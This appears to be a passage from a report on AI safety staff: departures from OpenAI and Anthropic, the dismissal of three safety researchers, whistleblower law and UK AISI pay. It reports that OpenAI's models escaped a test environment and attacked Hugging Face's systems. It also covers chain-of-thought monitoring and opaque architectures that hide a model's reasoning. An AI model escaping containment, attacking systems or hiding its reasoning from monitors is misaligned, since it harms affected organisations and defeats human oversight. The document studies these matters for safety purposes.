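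Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. An outsider can publicly criticise several companies but may never see the plans that an adviser inside a company does. Without a common unit for these two kinds of influence, a comparison cannot show whether his departure helped.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team, a different sort of unit despite its name, in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Early in 2026 OpenAI broke up the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI said the members now did similar work in other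 roles, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation.

If OpenAI's description is right, little technical safety research stopped when this team closed. The company did not disclose where the members went, so outsiders cannot check how similar their new work is to their old work. By August, Achiam had left his new post and the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

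### The preparedness post

OpenAI created its preparedness team in October 2023. The team's subjects included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and models that could copy or adapt themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Its first leader was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024, without announcing it publicly, OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning.

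Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then led the work but had stepped down by April 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company had spread preparedness across several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Scandinaro was appointed in February 2026, about 19 months after Madry's reassignment. For roughly the last ten of those months, no single named person held the post.

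OpenAI continued testing while it had no head of preparedness. In July 2025 it decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and added safeguards. Its worst-case tests of gpt-oss date from the following month. The teams could evidently run large evaluations without someone in the post, but the vacancy's effect on judgement is harder to see. A senior person responsible for all the dangers together might have asked for another test or argued for a delay, and a published safety document would not show that either was missing.

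The post changed again within six months of Scandinaro's arrival. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced that he was leaving. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. That was only weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

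OpenAI denied the report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, by then head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin points out that both sides agree that senior people in separate teams now handle the different dangers, so the dispute is largely about whether to call this disbanding the team.

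Constantin concluded that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI says Jain does, but she also oversees the rest of the company's safety work. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. If the Financial Times is right, though, OpenAI gave up the broad role it had hired him from Anthropic to fill.

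Adnkronos argues that the loss of one safety team after another is hard to explain as coincidence. Each change came as the team's leader left or took a different job, and a team built around one well-known person seems easy to dissolve when that person goes. But OpenAI was also losing senior people in other departments. ETV Bharat lists its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer among those who left in 2026. General turnover probably explains some of what happened to the safety teams, but it is a weaker explanation for the refused requests for computing power in 2023 and 2024.

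### How much bargaining power scarce staff have

Safety specialists are hard to replace, but threatening to leave wins them concessions only if managers would miss their work. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The company could not have continued without them, and within days he was back in charge. OpenAI could, however, keep selling ChatGPT without the 25 or so members of its Superalignment team, and the team did not get the chips it asked for.

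The revolt also worked against some of the people most worried about safety. It reversed a decision Sutskever had supported, and he and several other directors lost their board seats. Staff who build and sell the product also have bargaining power, and they far outnumber safety staff.

Public resignations can embarrass a company into acting. Within two weeks of Leike's resignation, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on safety decisions. The timing suggests his criticism had some effect, though the board may have already planned the committee, and Altman was one of its first members.

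A specialist probably has the most influence just before accepting a job, when the company wants to hire her and she can still refuse. Altman first said publicly that he and Scandinaro would work on changes across OpenAI when he announced the hire, so his statement does not show whether Scandinaro had made this a condition of taking the job. Someone who already works at a company has less protection. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that OpenAI dismissed the three in autumn 2026 for what it called a significant breach of trust in handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that their safety concerns were the reason.

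### What outsiders can measure

Outside ratings are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and they do not show a decline. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a D+ in December 2024, a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December 2025. During those twelve months, the company lost its second head of preparedness and did not name a replacement.

The grades are poor evidence that the departures did no harm. The institute published the first grades after OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness, so there is no earlier grade to compare. It also changed its criteria between editions, and it gives credit for published policies, which remain in place after the people who wrote them leave.

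Testing time would be a more direct measure, but the available figures come from unnamed people. Fortune's sources said staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model now had days. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Commercial pressure could have shortened the tests even if nobody had left, though a team that has lost its senior people is less able to resist that pressure. Fortune reports that Mira Murati, who announced her resignation as chief technology officer in September 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side.

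No public data track the share of computing power that any of the main companies devotes to safety over time. Glass.ai's headcount covers only March 2026. Researchers could count safety publications by company and year, but the counts would lag departures by months and miss the unpublished tests that most affect a release. The evidence that departures damaged OpenAI's safety work therefore comes mainly from former staff and unnamed insiders. Their accounts of Superalignment agree on the central point, which makes them credible there, but they contain little about the company's safety work as a whole.

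### Testing a rival's models without hiring its staff

Companies can share some safety knowledge without recruiting each other's researchers. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

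Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. It also found that every model except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with a developer's rules, but worse than its own reasoning models at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. In one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful.

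Each company had its models examined by people who had built different tests and had no reason to defend the product, so each gained without a loss to the other. Staff moves may have made the arrangement easier, because many people at Anthropic had once worked at OpenAI, but that is a guess.

The exercise tested models that the companies had already released, so the findings came too late to affect those releases. Neither company opened its training process or unreleased systems to the other, and the two sets of tests were too different for a strict ranking. The companies also remained rivals. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A pilot of this kind cannot replace the years of judgement that a researcher who changes employers brings to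 models still in training.

### If AI systems did the research

The shortage of specialists would matter less if AI systems could do their work. The central idea of OpenAI's Superalignment project was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on a large scale. The team would first use AI systems to help judge answers that people found hard to evaluate. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to misbehave and check that its methods caught them.

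If the plan worked, a company would lose less when a researcher resigned, because the automated researchers would stay at the company. A rival that hired her would gain less, unless it had comparable systems. In the table, the replacement's work and the runner-up's work would both rise towards the level of hers.

The plan would also make safety work depend even more on computing power, which Superalignment failed to obtain. A few people would still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, since a misaligned system could produce flawed research that looked sound. OpenAI's definition of success included evidence that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. Automation could therefore reduce the number of people needed to run experiments, but make it harder to replace those who can check the results and argue successfully for computing power.

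## What company researchers may disclose, and what happens when they speak out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI approached. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up equity so he could criticise the company in future. This was puzzling because departing employees normally lose only their unvested shares.

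### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported the reason in May 2024. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The researcher in the earlier example, who leaves 30 months into a $960,000 grant, would normally forfeit only the unvested $360,000. If she refused to sign an agreement like OpenAI's, she could also lose the other $600,000.

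Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known its documents allowed this. Within a week of Piper's first report, the company promised not to cancel vested shares. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. OpenAI had not announced any such plan beforehand, so publicity very probably caused the change.

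Former employees could now criticise OpenAI, but they still could not disclose its confidential information. On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All those still working at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism of risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

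The signatories complained that they could not lawfully give details of the dangers, so their silence is weak evidence that they had nothing to report. Critics still faulted the letter for saying little about the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details the signatories gave, and *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a Northwestern University centre on AI safety, called the letter's focus on legalities disappointing.

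### The choices open to a worried employee

An employee who thinks her company is taking an unacceptable risk can object internally, where she can use confidential evidence and reach the people who make the decision. She may lose promotions or goodwill for it, and if the company overrules her, nobody outside may learn that she objected. Some companies have tolerated quite blunt dissent, even in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a post in which Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

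A researcher who signs a public letter shares the risk with the other signatories, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of people. The organisers face more risk. A letter to be signed by staff at several rival companies also has to leave out each company's secrets, so it can show how many people are worried but provides little evidence for their worries.

A company researcher who consults an outside expert gets a second opinion from someone who does not depend on the company's share price. If her employer has not approved the contact, she could be fired, lose her unvested shares and be sued over trade secrets. Talking to a lawyer is safer, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

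Researchers usually have the best legal protection when they report a concern to an authority. But the authority must have the power to act, and much of what worries safety staff breaks no law. In a small team, the employer may also guess who made the report.

A researcher who resigns quietly loses her unvested shares but keeps her professional relationships. The company loses an internal critic, and outsiders cannot tell her from someone who left for better pay. If she resigns publicly, she loses the same shares and perhaps future jobs in the industry. Her resignation can attract a lot of attention for a few days, but she stops seeing new evidence as soon as she leaves.

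Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that more staff should object loudly, and that some should resign and speak out. He thinks this works because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and retain people. His argument is strongest when the objectors include the engineers a company needs to build and sell its models.

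### The case for secrecy

An AI company's most valuable secrets include its model architectures, the designs that determine how its models process information. An architectural idea may be short enough to explain in a single message, and the company cannot undo the leak once a rival learns it. A company that tolerates informal sharing may also lose its legal rights over the secret for failing to take reasonable steps to protect it.

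Spies also want AI companies' secrets. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that, weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. A careless message between well-meaning researchers would be as useful to a foreign government as a recording from a hidden microphone.

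Secrecy can also serve safety. If one company finds a design that makes models more capable but harder to monitor, its rivals may all copy it once they hear of its success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. An employee who leaks such a design to warn people could help start that race. Disclosing unpublished safety tests can also be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon may help others do the same.

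Companies also need to trust outside assessors before giving them access, and one leak could end access for all of them. Anthropic has given METR's staff "employee-like access", but tells its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI was therefore not unusual in treating its designs as off limits even to safety organisations it worked with.

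These are good reasons to control technical designs, but they do not justify preventing criticism or concealing that a safety problem exists. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Technical designs and safety problems can also overlap, because an architecture can be both a trade secret and the reason a model is hard to monitor.

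### The dispute over readable reasoning

Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* before either joined OpenAI. Korbak was then at UK AISI, and Balesni was at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The paper's argument depends on how most current models generate text. They write one small piece at a time, and each piece passes through a fixed number of processing layers, which limits how many reasoning steps a model can complete before writing something down. On a hard problem, it has to write out intermediate results and read them back, so people can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. The text is imperfect evidence because a model may leave out steps it could complete without writing.

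Training can make the written reasoning less reliable, and a change of architecture could make much of it unnecessary. In a design with "opaque recurrence", the model feeds its internal state back into itself and can reason for longer without writing anything. For that reasoning, people would have only large arrays of numbers, which they cannot yet reliably interpret. The paper therefore recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, and consider the results when choosing how to train and release the models.

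A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models. Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, Ryan Greenblatt, responded with a draft plan under which companies would not build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki.

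By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hid a model's reasoning. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was investigating its agents' July attack on Hugging Face by using their written reasoning. It let METR conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR then contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an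 encrypted messaging app.

Greenblatt was now both an outside campaigner against opaque architectures and a contractor on an inquiry OpenAI had approved. This probably made it harder to tell which conversations with him OpenAI had authorised.

### The phone inspections and the dismissals

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.

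About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, which would put the phone inspections in September. Neither side appears to have disputed this sequence, but they disagree about the reasons.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
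|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt | The same as for Korbak |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access and did not remove it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

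Wang's account is the most detailed. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her access to the recruiting inbox, which appeared alongside her own email on her phone. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she immediately told the executive, asked IT staff again to remove her access, and did not share what she had read.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. They also said they received no written explanation. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI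 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. On 9 October it referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR via KJZZ, 2026). It later described a "pattern of misconduct" (*OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, The Hans India) but still gave no details.

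### Which account is more convincing

Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. OpenAI's comment about Wang supports him to some extent. If the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something she did with that access or to other conduct it has never described. The three had also worked on several of the subjects that were most uncomfortable for OpenAI that year.

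On the other hand, The Information's report was an obvious reason for the investigation, which also covered other employees. Many AI companies would investigate a suspected leak about the architecture of their newest model. OpenAI had also tolerated public criticism from Korbak and Balesni while they worked there. Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution, as Korbak pointed out, but they destroy the records that could have settled what he and Balesni told Greenblatt.

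OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing a secret, invading someone's privacy or weakening its position in a lawsuit. Mowshowitz accepts this, but says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of the company's record. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that his real offence was taking security concerns to the board.

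Balesni has raised a third possibility, that it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". OpenAI could have sincerely suspected a leak but reached the wrong conclusion about three people who regularly spoke to outsiders. The public evidence fits this explanation at least as well as it fits deliberate retaliation, but it does not rule out serious misconduct.

### Fear among colleagues

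On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, and asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning outside auditors, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

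The evidence of fear is second-hand. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but no named current employee appears to have confirmed this. Frightened staff would be unlikely to say so publicly, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence either way. Fear would be understandable, because an employee who does not know what three colleagues did wrong cannot tell how to avoid doing the same.

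OpenAI told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. It later said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. So the dismissals had not ended the relationship, though the three had feared they might. The pilot cannot be credited to the letter, because Altman had already promised on 12 September to expand outside assessors' access. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman. In their letter, which had no legal force, they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

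### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his widely shared warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of interconnected crises. He also saw in himself and in wider society the pressure to set aside what matters most, and he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing.

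In *Why I Left Anthropic*, posted under the name mrinank, Sharma said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so much interest. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, called his work critical to safety at Anthropic and other companies, according to Eastern Eye. No change in company policy can be traced to Sharma's letter.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned from the company the same week. She said in the New York Times that she had deep reservations about its strategy, including advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already begun testing the advertisements and did not withdraw them in response. Two co-founders of xAI also left that week. News reports grouped these departures together, but only Sharma worked mainly on preventing serious harm from AI.

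### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help create ways of slowing automated AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who according to the dismissed researchers' letter coined the term "pacing", put the total at 1,386 including herself, and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at these companies.

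Most of the signatories were probably not safety staff. Even if the true number of safety staff was 50 per cent higher than the 373 in Glass.ai's March count, and all of them had signed, they would make up only about 40 per cent of the signatories. The letter is therefore better evidence of concern across the companies' workforces than among safety specialists.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 7 September drew much wider public attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He had spent three years researching how to train models and was not safety staff. He had joined Anthropic from OpenAI only that year, so under the usual vesting schedule he would have left without any Anthropic shares.

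Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to be first.

Two people who still worked on safety at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Their statements about the state of alignment research are stronger evidence than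 Coxon's, because that research is their job.

Five days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei publicly backed the idea of pacing, and Altman agreed with him. Coxon's warning very likely affected the timing, since it had drawn the attention of politicians and the public to the subject. But employees had made the same argument in their letter at least six weeks earlier, and both companies had already paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after the letter appeared.

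Coxon was responding to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he called something of a "holy s—" moment. Korbak had helped make that report possible by arguing for METR's access and then acting as OpenAI's contact. His influence was less visible than Coxon's, but Coxon would have had less reason for alarm without a detailed account of the incident.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before he published his criticism. He first worked on training models to operate a computer through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful actions. He then led a team that ran internal research infrastructure. Like Coxon, he was not on the safety staff. According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, Zarkesh dated his letter to former colleagues 26 November, updated it on 1 December and posted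 about it on X the next day.

Zarkesh credited Anthropic with important alignment research and with sacrifices such as delaying the pretraining of its next model. He criticized a line of reasoning he called "competitive altruism". If a company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, it can conclude that it has a moral duty to stay ahead of them. Any precaution that threatens its lead then begins to look irresponsible.

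He gave examples that others can check. Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions. It had also decided to stop offering zero data retention, then reversed that decision. Under zero data retention, the company keeps no record of a customer's exchanges, which makes misuse harder to detect. He added that when OpenAI published data from its training runs, Anthropic's staff tended to see a competitive motive, because a sincere one would have raised doubts about Anthropic's own need to race.

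Anthropic could answer that a responsible company has no influence if it falls far behind. Zarkesh's argument does not refute this, but it explains why the company's staff might accept that answer too readily. He said he noticed the effect on his own judgement only after leaving. It is too early to attribute any change at Anthropic to a letter published in early December.

### What whistleblower law covers

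American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so most employees need a specific law to protect them. California's main law for AI companies, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to prevent such reports.

SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority,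 a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

An older and broader California law protects employees who report a suspected breach of almost any law to the government or to a manager. It would cover Coxon or Zarkesh as fully as a safety specialist, but it does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill that would override much of the AI legislation in California and other states. It is unclear whether the bill would override SB 53's whistleblower protections.

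Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers generally, including contractors, when they report to federal regulators, Congress or people inside the company. Reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger could be protected even if the company broke no law. Workers who won their claims could get their jobs back with double back pay.

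The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. They may report internally or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if earlier reports brought no suitable action, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must prove that it had another reason. British law is less specific about AI, but it protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not the employer has broken the law.

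### How the law applies to the three dismissals

Korbak and Balesni have a good argument that SB 53 covers their jobs, since both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. It is less clear from the public description of Wang's work whether the law covers her job. The law would not protect the conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is an authority or a colleague. Permission from OpenAI could show that the conversations were within company policy, but it would not make them protected reports.

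Their internal warnings are a more promising basis for a legal claim. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive, and Korbak says he spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. A court would have to decide whether these warnings described a specific and substantial danger or a general worry about future designs. If the warnings qualified and the researchers showed that they contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. It would then have to present in court the details it has so far kept private.

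California law also limits an employer's power to demand an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. OpenAI could rely on that exception for chats with a suspected leaker, but would find it harder to justify a wider search of someone's phone.

Grassley's bill would probably improve Wang's position, because its protection does not depend on a narrow description of an employee's job. EU law would do little for someone employed in California. It would most clearly protect a researcher in Europe who reported a breach of the AI Act to an authority, or who went public when that failed.

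None of these laws would ordinarily protect a private conversation with an outside safety researcher. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked companies to let employees take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR is such an organisation, but an employee who speaks to it still depends on the company to permit the conversation and to say accurately afterwards what it permitted.

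## How government testing institutes recruit against company pay

Tomek Korbak worked for UK AISI before he joined OpenAI. The institute recruits from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies, but it rarely pays technical staff more than £145,000 a year and cannot offer them shares. To compete, it has obtained exceptions to some civil service rules and offers kinds of work that a company cannot.

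### From advert to first day

In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was hiring for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether safety tests stay reliable when models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists up to six stages: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Applicants could show their ability through blog posts or other public work instead of academic papers. The institute also wanted people who could supervise AI agents and check their output.

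Applicants for non-technical posts, such as policy jobs, have two to four interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task. Civil service interviewers often expect answers in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), but the institute does not require it. That probably helps people who have never applied for a government job.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is American. For non-technical roles, the institute must follow the civil service's ordinary rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another qualifying status, so an American policy analyst without a settled right to live in Britain would usually be ineligible.

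Before starting, every recruit must pass a criminal record check and meet the government's baseline security standard. Some roles also require a Counter Terrorist Check or Security Clearance, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or Developed Vetting, which is for the most sensitive work and usually requires at least ten. A *Research Scientist* listing on IT Jobs Watch, for a post on strategic awareness, specified Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. Another post listed there, for research on chemical and biological risks, was largely restricted to UK nationals because of the vetting, regardless of the general nationality rule.

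A specialist who has spent her career in San Francisco could therefore join the transparency team soon after getting a visa, but might wait years to qualify for some of the weapons work. Access to secret intelligence gives a government its clearest advantage over companies in the weapons work, but vetting also leaves that work with the fewest eligible applicants.

### How the institute gets round civil service pay

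The British government pays civil servants by grade and has a separate framework for digital and data specialists that allows somewhat higher pay. UK AISI's technical posts are outside that framework, on the ground that they require deep expertise in advanced AI. The institute pays a base salary in line with ordinary grades, plus a "technical allowance" that can nearly double it. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* advert gave these figures in August 2026. The last column applies the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, which the government pays on base salary only.

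| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

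The institute expected to hire for the transparency team at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for exceptional candidates.

The UK institute has paid allowances on top of base salaries from the start. The Stack reported in 2023 that the new institute was advertising salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Its safeguards lead would receive a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000.

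The AI Security Institute's undated *Cyber Security researcher* advert, which predates the 2026 figures, lists the same total pay at every level but lower base salaries. Because the totals haven't changed, the institute's offer has fallen after inflation. At Level 7, the base salary has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A civil service pay rise therefore adds nothing to the advertised total, though pension contributions have increased by about £1,700.

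In its August 2025 advert, *Research Director* (2025), the AI Security Institute gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the general range for senior technical staff, but said it would consider paying the research director more. Treasury rules on senior pay may explain the £145,000 ceiling. From 2018, they required ministerial approval for new public-sector salaries of £150,000 or more.

### How large the pay gap is

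The figure most often compared with the institute's pay is £630,000. City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* found six research engineering roles at Anthropic's London office with salaries up to that amount, before stock options. One of the original adverts, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, lists an annual salary of £260,000 to £630,000. The top of that range is about 4.3 times UK AISI's pay ceiling.

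The comparison is accurate but not very fair, because the post is for building larger and more capable models. Anthropic's London post in alignment science is closer to the institute's work. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listing gives its salary as £260,000 to £370,000.

| London post | Advertised pay, excluding shares | Top of range compared with £145,000 |
|---|---|---|
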